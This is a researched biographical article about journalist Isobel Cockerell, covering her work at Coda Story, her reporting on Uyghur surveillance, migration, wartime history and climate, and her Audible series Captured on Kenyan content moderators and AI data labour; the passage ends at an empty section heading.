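# Isobel Cockerell: Career at Coda Story and Reporting on Artificial Intelligence

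## Education, early work and roles at Coda Story

Isobel Cockerell is a British journalist and a senior reporter at Coda Story, a non-profit newsroom that follows selected crises over time instead of covering the daily news. She joined in October 2018, after graduating from Columbia Journalism School in New York. In 2020 she won a European Press Prize for reporting on the surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of north-west China. In 2025 she co-presented *Captured*, an Audible series on the beliefs and labour behind the AI industry.

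Cockerell came to AI through reporting on surveillance and propaganda, and her biographies mention no training in computing. She therefore tends to ask about power: who controls the technology, who does the badly paid work behind it, and why some of the people building it talk about the future in religious terms.

Authoritarian technology is Coda Story's name for its coverage of technology that states or companies use to watch, control or silence people. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do most intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task.

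### Education and first jobs

Both of Cockerell's parents are journalists, and she grew up with newspapers and the BBC's ten o'clock news, according to Davenport (2020), in *Isobel Cockerell on What is Next for the Uyghur Minority*, an interview for the European Press Prize. HuffPost's *Isobel Cockerell* page, a contributor's profile from her student years, describes her as a freelance writer and arts editor in the last year of an English degree at Bristol University, about to leave for postgraduate study at Cambridge. She had spent two years as a writer and opinion editor at the Bristol Tab, a student news site. She also reviewed for the Bristol Theatre Review in winter and the Edinburgh Fringe Review in summer.

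The main source for Cockerell's time between Bristol and Columbia is a weaker one, a directory of company staff called The Org. Its *Isobel Cockerell* entry lists an MPhil from Cambridge and three jobs: assistant editor at Bonhams Magazine (owned by the auction house), digital producer at the television company FremantleMedia, and production assistant at USA Today. It also lists internships at the Museum of Modern Art, the Peggy Guggenheim Collection, the Huffington Post, The Tab and the Daily Mail. It gives no dates for any of these, so their order is uncertain.

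Other sources confirm parts of The Org's list. The HuffPost profile mentions the Bristol course and the plan to go to Cambridge, and the European Press Prize's 2020 biography, *Isobel Cockerell*, names USA Today among the organisations she had worked for. Only The Org lists the completed Cambridge degree and the jobs at Bonhams and FremantleMedia. Columbia is much better documented. The European Press Prize and Coda Story both name it, and Agor's *Isobel Cockerell* page, a 2025 profile on an events site, specifies a master's degree. If The Org's list is right, she had worked around museums, an auction house and television before she became an investigative reporter, and had held no job that dealt mainly with technology.

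### Coda Story and its method

Natalia Antelava, Coda Story's co-founder and editor-in-chief, comes from Tbilisi, Georgia. According to the Davis Center's *Natalia Antelava* profile, she began as a freelancer in West Africa and then served as the BBC's resident correspondent in the Caucasus, Central Asia, the Middle East, Washington and India. After an assignment in Yemen, she started looking for another way to work, because stories that still deserved attention were dropped when editors lost interest and no reporter remained on the ground. In *How single issue platform Coda Story reports on the bigger picture*, she argued that journalists are bad at staying on stories "because we treat every story as a snapshot in time". With Ilan Greenberg, a magazine writer, she devised Coda Story as a website that would put a team of journalists on one crisis at a time and keep them there.

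The first crisis Coda Story covered was Russia's campaign against LGBTQ people. The newsroom started with $30,000 raised through crowdfunding, according to *Our Impact*, its account of its own history. In January 2016, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the news business, reported that the site was in the first month of a three-month pilot. Its homepage featured a video profile of a transgender woman in Georgia, portraits of LGBTQ people in Armenia's capital and an overview of the Kremlin's public position on gay rights. The reporters planned to follow trends that might take months to emerge, and to keep reporting after other outlets had left.

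Coda relaxed that single-issue rule as the newsroom grew. By 2022 it had five standing themes: authoritarian technology, global disinformation networks, historical revisionism, the climate crisis and what it calls the war on science (the manipulation of scientific facts). It now chooses subjects by looking for "currents", or patterns beneath the daily headlines, and tries to connect cases from different countries. In CIMA's *Covering the Authoritarian Playbook*, Antelava said the aim was a method of reporting that examines the root causes of global crises.

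The idea of currents is loose enough to cover almost any subject, so Cockerell could move from Chinese surveillance to European history to Silicon Valley without changing employer, as long as she could show how each subject related to power. The best evidence that the idea helps Coda see things early is Coda Story's own account that CNN and The New York Times drew on its earlier work on Kremlin influence operations when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

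Coda relies on foundation grants and private donations, and is a tax-exempt charity in the United States. It described itself as a $1.7 million organisation in 2022. In 2024 it had a team of twelve, and 65% of its audience was in the United States. The MacArthur Foundation's *Coda Media Inc* grant record includes $175,000 in 2025 for general operations, about a tenth of Coda's 2022 figure, and $8,400 for Coda to take part in international meetings.

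Coda Story's *About Coda* page names every supporter that has given $5,000 or more since the start of 2020, but not how much each gave. They include the Open Society Foundations and the National Endowment for Democracy, which is funded mainly by the US Congress and is the parent body of CIMA. Three others are funded by internet fortunes, which is relevant because Coda investigates technology companies: Luminate (eBay), Craig Newmark Philanthropies (Craigslist) and the Schmidt Family Foundation (Google). Coda states that it refuses donations that could create a conflict of interest, or appear to, and that donors have no control over its journalism, but outsiders cannot easily check how this policy works in practice. Coda's staff have still spoken openly about the industry. In 2025 Cockerell and Antelava sat on a panel about Silicon Valley's "AI emperors", which Reuters Institute's *International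 Journalism Festival 2025* (2025) recommended to visitors in Perugia.

### From reporter to senior reporter

Cockerell met Antelava in 2018. By then she had decided that she wanted to write long narrative pieces and that she did not necessarily belong in the fast news she had grown up with. Antelava wanted the same kind of detailed reporting, and Davenport presents their meeting as the turning point. Coda also gave Cockerell time that a daily newsroom would seldom give a reporter in her first years. In Free Press Unlimited's *Georgian partner Coda Story wins European Press Prize*, she explained that the article that won her the 2020 prize took about a month to write, after long interviews through an interpreter, and that two Coda editors worked on it with her.

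In 2020 Cockerell was living in Tbilisi and also working on Covid-19, with an emphasis on disinformation. Coda then had a team of reporters who tracked false stories on social media, and a newsletter on the subject called Infodemic. The work left her sceptical about fact-checking, the usual remedy. She told Davenport that the "most clumsy and crude" campaigns had the greatest effect and did their damage as soon as they appeared, and that fact-checking did not undo it. This was an observation from her reporting, given without figures, and it would be hard to establish in general. It does fit the kind of journalism she had chosen, since a reporter who doubts that corrections work has good reason to investigate how a falsehood arose and who gained from it.

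Isobel Cockerell became a reporter for Coda in October 2018, according to the Orwell Foundation biography that accompanies her pieces shortlisted for an Orwell Prize. She was a senior reporter by 2023, when the International Journalism Festival in Perugia listed her under that title. The Org lists her as a senior reporter from October 2018, but that probably just combines her current title with her starting date. Coda Story's *Isobel Cockerell* page still listed her as a senior reporter in July 2026. None of her biographies mentions a fellowship.

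The Orwell Foundation also names Cockerell as founder and producer of Coda LIVE, a show in which people tell reported stories from around the world to an audience. The show has become a fixture of ZEG, Coda's annual storytelling festival in Tbilisi, and Coda calls it the newsroom's flagship storytelling show on its *ZEG Network* page. It opened the June 2026 festival, which drew more than 1,000 participants. Six storytellers from places including Venezuela, Palestine and California took part, accompanied by music, film and illustration. Coda does not name the producer of that edition, so it is unclear whether Cockerell still runs the show.

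She has used the same form for her work on AI. At the 2025 festival she hosted a stage version of *Captured* with Christopher Wylie, the data scientist and whistleblower. The next day she discussed work, faith and paradise with Rusudan Gotsiridze, a Georgian bishop. ZEG Fest's *Program* (2025) introduced that session with the promises of eternal life, no more work and an end to suffering made by Silicon Valley's "tech evangelists". In October 2025 she spoke at ZEG's London edition.

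### Other outlets and changing subjects

Cockerell has also worked for other organisations as a writer, radio reporter and video journalist. The European Press Prize and the Orwell Foundation both list WIRED, The Daily Beast, the Huffington Post, USA Today, the Philippine news site Rappler and Eurasianet, which covers the Caucasus and Central Asia. Agor adds The Guardian and The Economist. These lists mix different kinds of work. She was a production assistant at USA Today, according to The Org, and some of the other names may refer to articles that Coda shared with its more than 60 partner publications. Noema's *Isobel Cockerell* page has two articles from 2023, one about people who release boar, beavers and other rare species into the wild without permission, and the other about extractive industry and the climate in Sweden's Arctic.

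Cockerell's biographies do not list Russia or the former Soviet states among her subjects, even though Coda began by covering the Kremlin's treatment of LGBTQ people and she lived for a time in Georgia. The closest they come to a regional speciality is a mention of Eurasianet. She joined after Coda had widened its coverage, and her best-known early work was about China.

The table shows how the subjects listed in her biographies have changed over the years. The Stranger's Guide biography, *Isobel Cockerell*, dates from 2023 or shortly after.

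| Date | Biography | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | European Press Prize | Disinformation, the war on science, authoritarian technology |
| 2023 | The Orwell Foundation | Disinformation, the war on science, authoritarian technology |
| 2023 or 2024 | Stranger's Guide | Historical reckonings, surveillance, conspiracies, climate |
| 2025 | Agor | Technology, climate, migration, historical reckoning |
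| July 2026 | Coda Story | Historical reckonings, dystopia, surveillance, conspiracies, climate |

In the earlier descriptions, she works on three of Coda's standing themes, under Coda's names for them. The later ones read more like a list of her own interests. History and climate appear, and every version after the Orwell Foundation's includes "historical reckoning", or how a country faces its past crimes. The label "authoritarian technology" disappears, although surveillance covers much of the same ground.

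The wording needs some caution as evidence of when her work changed. The 2020 and 2023 texts are nearly identical, as are the last one and the one in Stranger's Guide, apart from the added word "dystopia". Organisations evidently reused a standard paragraph, perhaps for years, so her work may well have changed before the descriptions did. The lists of her subjects also lag behind her work on AI. Agor comes closest, mentioning a forthcoming six-part series on Silicon Valley's influence on religion, work, journalism and culture, but the nearest term in its list of her subjects is "technology". More than a year after *Captured*, Coda's own list did not include artificial intelligence.

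## Reporting on surveillance, migration, history and climate

Cockerell became known for an investigation of surveillance in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Police there could arrest a Uyghur for contact with a foreign phone number, so she looked for people who had already left. She found them in Zeytinburnu, a working-class district of Istanbul with the largest Uyghur community in Turkey. *The Uyghur women fighting China's surveillance state* (Cockerell, 2019) follows several women there, some of whom had fled without their husbands.

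Coda published the article, with her video, on 9 May 2019. WIRED also ran it, under the title *Inside China's Massive Surveillance Operation*. OODA Loop, a security news site, referred readers to both. The author's note under Coda's version lists her as Coda's fellow in partnership with Columbia Journalism School, a post her later biographies leave out.

### Phones, faces and voices in Xinjiang

Nurjamal Atawula got her first smartphone in 2011, in the oasis town of Hotan, and used it to photograph her children and send her husband strings of emoji. In 2013 she downloaded WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Friends told her the government could track people through their phones, but at first she did not believe them. In early 2016 police began making routine checks on her home. They regularly called her husband to the station because he used WeChat to talk to friends in Turkey, which they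 saw as a possible sign of extremism.

The family decided to move to Turkey. Atawula's husband sent her ahead while he waited for the children's passports, and the authorities arrested him on the day she left. Her phone stopped working when she arrived in June 2016. By the time she had repaired it, all her friends and relatives had deleted her from WeChat. After that she had one Skype call with her mother, which lasted eleven and a half minutes, and received a letter from her brother that a traveller had smuggled out in a packet of tissues.

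WeChat had at first given Uyghurs more freedom. About a million of them were using it by 2013, and for around a year they talked openly about politics and religion, according to Aziz Isa and Rachel Harris, two scholars who studied the app. In May 2014 the Chinese government required WeChat and its rivals to let it monitor their users. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, found in 2016 that the app was also censoring messages by keyword. Relatives in Xinjiang turned to a code in which "admitted to hospital" meant that someone was in a camp, a half-fallen rose meant an arrest, and a sun meant "I am alive". By late 2017 most Uyghurs in Turkey had lost all contact with their families.

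Amina Abduwayit, a businesswoman from Urumqi, the regional capital, described how police collected her biometric data. They scanned her face while telling her to laugh and then to glare. They took blood and DNA samples at a police station full of other Uyghurs there for the same reason. Then they made her read aloud from a newspaper story about a traffic accident for one minute, three times, because they thought she was faking a low voice.

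Miyesser Mijit, a student whose name Cockerell changed, first saw face recognition in 2013, when her brother, a policeman, brought home a device slightly bigger than a phone. He scanned her face and entered her approximate age, and the device showed all her information, including her home address. On a visit in 2015, she saw these devices every few hundred feet and had to pass a scan to enter a supermarket, a shopping mall or a hospital.

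Cockerell mentions artificial intelligence only once, when she introduces iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that specialises in speech recognition. Human Rights Watch had found indications in 2017 that iFlytek supplied police in Xinjiang with voiceprint technology, which identifies people by their speech. Face recognition also relies on machine learning, but Cockerell presents it only as police equipment. She cites the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who put the number of cameras in Urumqi at more than 160,000 by 2016.

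| Technology | Main evidence in the article | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and censorship of WeChat | Government rules, Citizen Lab, exiles' accounts | None |
| Face recognition | Accounts by Mijit and Abduwayit | None |
| DNA and blood collection | Abduwayit's account | None |
| Voice recognition | Abduwayit's account, Human Rights Watch | Through iFlytek |
| Street cameras | Zenz and Leibold | None |

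Much of the article therefore relies on the memories of people who had fled, and readers cannot check most of these accounts individually. Gulbahar Jalilova, who was detained for more than fifteen months, kept a notebook with the names of the women in her cell and the reasons for their arrests, such as downloading WhatsApp or storing a scholar's phone number. She had trouble with her memory after her release, so even this record has limits. But the accounts agree on the main points, and the institutions Cockerell cites had reached similar conclusions by other means. China first denied that the camps existed and later called them vocational training centres. Its foreign ministry dismissed Turkey's criticism of the camps as groundless.

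The exiles used their own phones to protest. In April 2018, the activist Halmurat Harri filmed himself in his Helsinki bathroom demanding freedom for his parents, then asked other Uyghurs to make videos too. In Zeytinburnu, Cockerell watched the poet Abduweli Ayup film Abduwayit listing the relatives she believed were in detention. By then, hundreds of Uyghurs in Turkey had put their stories online. Speakers often covered their faces at first, but more showed them as the year went on.

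Gene Bunin, who runs a database of people missing in Xinjiang, told Cockerell that he had heard of releases within 24 hours of a relative's video. He took this as a strong sign that the authorities were reacting. His evidence is second-hand, and the timing alone does not prove that a video caused a release. In December 2018, Kalbinur Tursun was scrolling through a Uyghur WhatsApp group in the shop she managed when she saw a video of children playing a game, apparently in a state-run institution. She recognised one of them as her six-year-old daughter, whose voice she had not heard for two years.

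### The European Press Prize and the cameras in London

Coda Story's *The Uyghur women fighting China's surveillance state* won the Distinguished Reporting Award at the 2020 European Press Prize, which reprinted it on its website. Davenport, the interviewer for the prize, called it "forensic and highly informative", though this was not a judges' citation. She reports that three-quarters of the Uyghurs who fled to Turkey were women, whereas the article cites local activists' estimate that women make up 65% of the Uyghur population there.

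In the same interview, Cockerell argued that Xinjiang's surveillance industry was also a Western problem. She told Davenport that companies active there "routinely sell huge contracts to democracies" and that one of them was watching Londoners' every move. She did not name the company in the published interview.

Data from Samuel Woodhams, a digital rights researcher, later supported the first part of her claim. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the data came from freedom of information requests to all 32 London councils and 20 other large city councils in the United Kingdom. About two-thirds owned equipment from two Chinese companies accused of links to the repression of Uyghurs. At least 28 owned products from Hikvision, the world's largest supplier of video surveillance, which also sold to police in Xinjiang. Cockerell's remark about Londoners went further than this evidence, which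 identifies the cameras' manufacturers but does not establish that a Chinese company was watching the footage.

Cockerell continued to report on the Uyghurs for Coda Story. Her later pieces include a newsletter on the censorship of complaints about Covid lockdowns in Xinjiang and Tibet, and *Escaping China with a spoon and a rusty nail*, which she wrote with Hashim Mohammed.

### The 2023 Orwell shortlist

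Cockerell was one of nine finalists for the 2023 Orwell Prize for Journalism, a British award for political reporting. Yasmin Alibhai-Brown, who chaired the judges, praised the shortlist as a whole for its precise language and range of subjects (The Orwell Foundation, *Introducing the Finalists for The Orwell Prize 2023*, 2023). Gary Younge won by unanimous decision (Stafford, *Professor Gary Younge wins Orwell Prize for Journalism 2023*, 2023).

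Her entry consisted of four pieces for Coda Story and Audible. Two were written features about the legacies of the Second World War and fascism. The other two were episodes of Coda Story's *Undercurrents*, an eight-part Audible series on whether technology helps dictators more than democracy. One World Media longlisted the series for its podcast and radio award, according to Coda Story's *Podcasts* page.

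#### Nazi camps on Alderney

In a 2022 feature for Coda Story, Cockerell examined why so few people in Britain knew about the wartime German camps on Alderney, a three-mile-long island in the English Channel, and why Britain never put anyone on trial over them. Nearly all the island's inhabitants left in June 1940. The Germans then brought in forced labourers to fortify it and built a series of camps, two of which the SS ran as concentration camps.

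The official death toll was 337. Captain Theodore Pantcheff, a 24-year-old investigator for British intelligence, reached that number in 1945 by counting graves, and he warned that it might not be complete. Others have since suggested far higher totals:

| Source of the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Pantcheff, 1945 | 337 known |
| Caroline Sturdy Colls, forensic archaeologist | 701 to 986, with the true figure higher |
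| Marcus Roberts, heritage historian | At least 15,000 |
| Richard Kemp and John Weigold, military authors | 40,000 to 70,000 |

Cockerell does not choose between them. The feature gives a firmer account of what the British government did with Pantcheff's evidence. Researchers believe the Germans brought people of 27 nationalities to the island, including hundreds of French Jews, but the Foreign Office decided to treat the prisoners as Russians "for practical purposes". Britain then passed the investigation to the Soviet Union. When French war crimes investigators asked for a copy in 1947, British officials replied that most of the internees had been Russian and did not mention the French Jews.

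Sturdy Colls believes that Britain wanted to avoid the cost of holding trials. Britain held Carl Hoffman, the commandant in charge of the labourers, until 1948 and then let him return to Germany, where he died in 1974. For years people believed that the Soviets had hanged him in Kyiv, and the Foreign Office admitted what had happened only in the 1980s.

Cockerell also spoke to Lord Pickles, who led the British delegation to the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance and had urged the islanders to face their history. According to Sky History, he ordered an investigation into the island's past in 2023, and its findings came out the following May.

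#### Indian farm workers in Italy

Cockerell reported for Coda Story that many farm workers in the Pontine Marshes, south of Rome, become trapped there. An estimated 30,000 agricultural workers, most from Punjab in India, tend the area's fields. The marshes were a swamp until Mussolini's government drained them and turned them into farmland.

The workers are first trapped by debt. In 2009, Gurinder Dhillon borrowed $16,000 to pay agents in India for a visa, a ticket and travel that actually cost about $2,000. On arrival he worked up to 14 hours a day for 3.40 euros an hour, and could not see how he would ever repay the loan. Gangmasters, whom Italians call *caporali*, act as middlemen between the workers and the farm owners and control the work. Workers sometimes don't receive their wages. One, whom Cockerell calls Samrath, worked for three months without pay. Another, Ramneet, expected about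 1,300 euros for a month and received 125, when his rent alone was 600. In both cases the boss said the money had gone on taxes, but Samrath checked with the government office and found that the taxes had not been paid.

A worker who loses an official contract can also lose the right to stay in Italy, which makes it dangerous to complain. Marco Omizzolo, a sociologist who had helped 4,000 people strike in 2016 and now needed police protection to visit the area, predicted within months of Giorgia Meloni taking office that her government would make this worse. It had announced the end of "special protection" residence permits and proposed raising the limit on cash payments from 2,000 to 5,000 euros. The finding about working conditions has stronger support than this prediction, because the UN special rapporteur on contemporary slavery had also visited and concluded that many of the conditions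 in Italian agriculture amounted to forced labour.

#### A Uyghur exile in the Arctic

*Escaping China's Surveillance Net*, the 43-minute opening episode of *Undercurrents*, is about a young man who double-crosses his interrogators in Xinjiang and ends up in northern Norway. The outline matches the story of Memettursun Omer, which Cockerell (2022) had told in the Coda Story article *China's crackdown on Uyghurs reaches the Arctic*.

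Police arrested Omer in 2017 after he travelled abroad, and he spent more than ten months in detention. By his account, interrogators tied him to a chair and gave him electric shocks. He said cameras filmed him from all sides at night and turned to follow him if he moved in bed. He persuaded the interrogators that his father was an influential Uyghur activist in Germany. They sent him abroad in early 2018 to infiltrate the activists, collect their phone numbers and addresses, and report back over WeChat. From Dubai he called his father, who was really in Turkey, and joined him there.

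His handlers kept threatening him by phone until he gave their voice messages to Radio Free Asia, which published them. The calls then stopped, and he received only one more message. He played the recordings to Cockerell when she met him in Kirkenes, a Norwegian town near the Russian border. The recordings are better evidence of the threats than his memory alone, but the callers' identity still depends largely on his account.

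Other Uyghurs in Norway told her about similar pressure. Muetter Iliqud, a law student, wrote anonymous articles about human rights, and several months later security officers took printed copies to her grandmother in Xinjiang. Activists told Cockerell that "close to 100%" of Norway's roughly 2,500 Uyghurs faced surveillance, intimidation or censorship, but they had an interest in the issue and cited no survey. An official of the Norwegian Police Security Service confirmed more generally that China and other states spy on refugees in the country. The Chinese embassy denied the allegations. Little of this pressure required advanced technology, since a phone call from a relative's living room with a policeman present was often enough.

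#### Watching the Channel at Calais

*The Border Industrial Complex*, the last episode of *Undercurrents*, is about migrants in Calais who use smartphones to find their way and then meet a heavily monitored border. Cockerell had reported on the same subject in a feature for Coda Story, which she finished soon after 27 people drowned in the Channel on 24 November 2021.

She described surveillance at every stage of the journey. Hikvision cameras stood about every 50 feet along the Calais seafront. At the port, police used heat scanners and heartbeat and carbon dioxide detectors to find people hiding in trucks. Drones and military aircraft searched the sea, including a Boeing Poseidon that costs £35,000 an hour to fly. After the crossing, officials could also search migrants' phones. In 2018 the UK Border Force paid £133,000 to Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose equipment extracts data from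 phones. Migrants often threw their phones into the sea because they feared officials would use the contents against their asylum claims. She did not say that any of this equipment used AI.

British and French ministers defended the spending as a way to save lives. Cockerell contrasted this claim with the record number of crossings, more than 25,000 that year, and with Britain's training of border staff to push boats back towards France. Her evidence shows that the equipment had not stopped people from trying to cross, but not how many would have crossed or died without it. The feature's title pairs the heavy surveillance of Calais with a record number of deaths at sea, which suggests a closer connection than she demonstrates.

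Chris Cole, the director of a group that monitors drones, told Cockerell he expected everyone to eventually face what was being tested in Calais and on England's south coast. Cockerell also reported on the technology's use inland. Two further articles, which Coda Story lists under surveillance and control, covered a legal challenge to the GPS tagging of migrants in the UK and people who lived under round-the-clock monitoring.

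### Climate, nuclear power and rumour

Cockerell covers conflicts over land and energy in her climate work, including her two Noema articles on wildlife releases and Sweden's Arctic. A speaker biography lists a 2024 "European Climate Award", but no awarding body has confirmed it, so it can't be counted among her established prizes.

For her most detailed recent piece on energy, *How Italy's Chernobyl ghosts might stop a new atomic age*, Cockerell (2026) returned to Latina, the main city of the Pontine Marshes and the site of a disused nuclear power station. She asked why Italians still feared nuclear power forty years after the Chernobyl disaster, when their government wanted to bring it back. Italy had some of Europe's highest energy bills, relied heavily on imports and expected demand to grow as data centres opened in the north.

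The physical effect of Chernobyl on Italy was small. People in the north received an extra radiation dose of about 380 microsieverts over the following year, less than a fifth of the normal annual dose from natural sources. But the government advised people to avoid fresh vegetables and dairy without clearly explaining the danger, and stories spread about three-headed frogs and fish with four tails. Sergio Malossi, who monitored radiation at the Latina plant, measured the air himself and took the unwanted vegetables home for his family to eat. In 1987 nearly 80% of voters backed measures to end nuclear power in Italy, and in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94% rejected plans to revive it.

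The feature adds to the view Cockerell gave Davenport in 2020, that debunking does not undo the harm of disinformation. The Italian rumours were not necessarily disinformation, since nobody in her account spread them on purpose, but accurate measurements also failed to remove the fear. Barbara Curli, a historian, told her that the fear persisted because Italians already distrusted their institutions before Chernobyl, and because a 1976 accident at a chemical plant in Seveso had exposed tens of thousands of people to a toxic cloud. By this explanation, a correction fails partly because people do not trust whoever issues it. Cockerell also reports the critics' more practical objections, chiefly that Italy still has no permanent store for its radioactive waste.

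### How she builds a story

Cockerell usually begins with one person and a small, concrete moment. The Uyghur investigation starts with Atawula's first smartphone, the Italian farm story with the day Dhillon realised that an agent had tricked him, and the nuclear feature with a boy looking at a reactor on the horizon. She introduces history and statistics later, once the reader knows someone they affect. She often ends by returning to an earlier detail. Omer's handlers had warned him that they could find him wherever he could see the moon, and she closes his story by explaining that in Kirkenes the moon is not visible for six days each month.

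She also spends time where her subjects live and work. She met the Punjabi farm workers at their temple on a Sunday, usually their only day off. In Calais she went with volunteers who film the evictions of migrants as they followed police vans to six sites, and later she climbed the dunes where boats leave for England. She stayed in touch with Jackson, a teenager from South Sudan, who texted her from Kent after he crossed.

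Cockerell also includes people who disagree with a story's main argument. A British haulier in Calais told her that he found the scanners reassuring, because fumes in his van could have harmed anyone hiding inside. The director of the Alderney museum would speak to her only if they did not discuss slave labour, and she printed that condition. Her Uyghur stories include the Chinese government's denials. The Italian farm story is weaker in this respect, because it reports workers' serious accusations against farm owners but quotes no owner in reply.

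## How she came to report on AI: Captured and the workers in Kenya

In April 2024 Cockerell was at the Perugia journalism festival, listening to a panel on whether AI marked the end of journalism, when she received a voice note from Christopher Wylie. Wylie became known in 2018 for exposing Cambridge Analytica, a company that manipulated personal data to influence elections. He was supposed to meet her in Perugia, but a flood had stranded him in Dubai, and he recorded the message in a toilet at a party full of Silicon Valley venture capitalists. The guests were discussing how to live forever and how to prepare for a popular revolt.

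Cockerell tells this story in an essay for Coda Story. By then, she and Wylie had just started working together on the investigation. She does not say which of them proposed the subject. Her best-known earlier work hardly touched on AI, though the Uyghur investigation mentioned a speech-recognition company in passing. It is unclear whether she published anything mainly about AI before 2024.

In October 2023, before Cockerell reported on workers in Kenya, Coda Story (2023) published a long report by her colleague Erica Hellerstein on court battles there over the treatment of Facebook's moderators. One moderator, a former university teacher from Ethiopia, had been in the job only a few weeks when he saw his friends' faces in the content he was reviewing.

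### Making the series

Cockerell and Wylie worked together for more than a year and made the series with Becky Lipscombe. Audible released the six-part *Captured: The Secret Behind Silicon Valley's AI Takeover* in early April 2025. In California, the team interviewed people who build AI or invest in it, and Cockerell used their hopes for the technology to support her claim that AI is turning into a religion. In Nairobi, the team met people who had done the industry's lowest-paid work.

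Coda Story published a special issue of written articles under the same name, grouped by what it believes technology companies are capturing, such as "our destiny" and "our jobs". The articles include a San Diego nurse's views on AI in hospitals, a piece on chatbots that people use as therapists, and one on a lawyer and a neurobiologist who want legal protection for people's thoughts.

At Coda's 2025 festival in Tbilisi, Wylie explained part of the thinking behind the series in a live recording of the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe. He compared AI with the environmental movement before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Most of that book is data, he said, but people remembered its short prologue about a town where all the birds had died. He thought nobody had yet found a story that would make people feel what AI could do to their society. This helps explain why *Captured* relies so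 heavily on individual lives, as Cockerell's earlier work did.

The series has received little independent criticism. Cape Argus' *Unveiling the dark side of the tech elites* (2025), a short notice in a South African newspaper, called it "an eye-opening journey" and misspelled Cockerell's name. It reads more like an announcement than a review and does not examine the series' evidence. Most other attention came from events, including the 2025 Perugia panel and several of Coda's own.

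### Three workers in Nairobi

The reporting from Kenya is the best part of the series to check, because the text is public and the companies replied to it. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) is adapted from the series. Coda Story published it on 31 March 2025 under Cockerell's name alone, with a note that Wylie and Lipscombe had contributed reporting.

James Oyange, known as Mojez, was 25 when he took what he thought was a customer service job in a call centre. It turned out to be content moderation, reviewing online posts and removing those that broke a platform's rules. He watched videos of abuse, torture and beheadings while trying to meet hourly performance targets. Afterwards he would look at strangers in the street and wonder whether they were capable of the same acts. Growing used to the videos was one of the things that frightened him most.

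Mercy Chimwani worked for a business process outsourcing company, a contractor that hires and manages staff to do another company's work. She earned $180 a month, or about a dollar an hour. Her first task was data annotation, which means labelling images, text or video so that an AI system can learn from them. She outlined stop signs and pedestrians so that self-driving cars would learn to recognise hazards. She never knew the name of the AI company this work was for.

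Then the contractor moved Chimwani to a different client, Facebook's owner, Meta. The first video she had to review showed a fatal stabbing. Later she saw suicides and the rape of a young child, both streamed live. She kept going because she was saving for a house with a proper roof and a better school for her two daughters. In her essay, Cockerell adds that the work left Chimwani unable to sleep, and that Chimwani lost her job after she and her colleagues tried to form a union.

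Felix lives in Kibera, a large informal settlement where Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, began training young people for digital work. He signed up when it was still called Samasource. For a while the job changed his life, and he supported his mother and two children on a regular salary. But the work traumatised him, he was laid off, and he now feels that the company took advantage of people like him. He guessed that seven or eight out of ten people his age in the area had worked for Sama.

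Some of the moderators suing Meta said they earned 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($414) a month for watching horrific material eight hours a day, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That is more than twice Chimwani's pay, though still low for such work.

### Moderation and the training of AI

Cockerell presents all three as part of the hidden workforce that trains AI. Their jobs were different, however, and so were their complaints:

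| Worker | Client and contractor | Task | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyange | TikTok, through Majorel | Moderation | Violent material, hourly targets |
| Chimwani, first job | Unnamed AI company, through an unnamed BPO | Annotation of road images | Low pay |
| Chimwani, second job | Meta, through an unnamed BPO | Moderation | Violent material, low pay |
| Felix | Unnamed clients, through Sama | Unspecified digital work | Trauma, broken promises, loss of his job |

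Cockerell's article does not name Oyange's employer. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2026), which he co-wrote with academics and fellow members of the African Content Moderators Union, he moderated TikTok for Majorel, another outsourcing company, from 2022 to 2023. His account is therefore good evidence about the industry, but not about Sama or Meta, the companies at the centre of the article.

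When a moderator removes a video or leaves it up, the decision becomes a labelled example, and companies use large collections of these examples to train AI systems that detect banned material automatically. Cockerell explains in her essay that Chimwani's reviewing trained Meta's system to filter out such content by itself.

But the harm that Oyange and Chimwani describe came from watching violence. Chimwani does not report any distress from outlining stop signs, so her story does not show that annotation is traumatic in general, though it can be when the material is disturbing. Pidoux and colleagues cite a TIME investigation that found Kenyans earned less than two dollars an hour for classifying disturbing content to train ChatGPT. This is stronger evidence of how building chatbots harms workers than the three accounts in Cockerell's article.

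### What the companies replied

Coda Story printed the replies from Sama and OpenAI in full. Sama said that it "vehemently disputes" the accusations, including the claim that it gave moderators too little psychological support. According to the company, licensed counsellors were on site during all working hours and regularly walked the production floor. It said moderators had to attend at least one group session and one individual session a month, and could have as many more individual sessions as they wanted. Sama also said that moderators had medical benefits from their first day, including psychiatric care outside the company, and that recruits had to give express permission at four points before starting work.

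Cockerell does not refute this detailed answer in her article. She does not report how many sessions Chimwani or Felix attended, or whether recruits understood what they were agreeing to. Even if counselling was available, it may not have been enough. Two required sessions a month are not much for someone who watches killings all day, and a worker with an hourly target may find it hard to leave her desk for more.

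Sama also cited an anonymous employee survey. Overall satisfaction among production staff was 68%, and 78% of respondents believed the company put wellbeing first. Only 54% were happy with their salary, and 61% with their benefits. Sama called the survey recent but did not give its date or the number of respondents. If it was recent, it took place after Sama had stopped doing moderation, so it cannot show how moderators felt.

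Sama said it had left moderation completely by March 2023. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that Meta has given a Kenyan court the same date in a separate case. Sama also said, wrongly, that employees complained only after it had left. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, had sued it ten months before it left.

Cockerell's own summary is also slightly inaccurate. She writes that Sama cancelled its contracts with Meta and OpenAI, but Sama kept doing other work for Meta. It announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi when that work ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

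OpenAI gave a shorter reply, saying that people should do annotation work "humanely and willingly" and that it had its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. It acknowledged "a challenging project" for its workers in Kenya and elsewhere and called their efforts immensely valuable, but did not mention what they earned. Meta did not respond to Cockerell. It has said elsewhere that it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading conditions", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

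### Later surveys of workers

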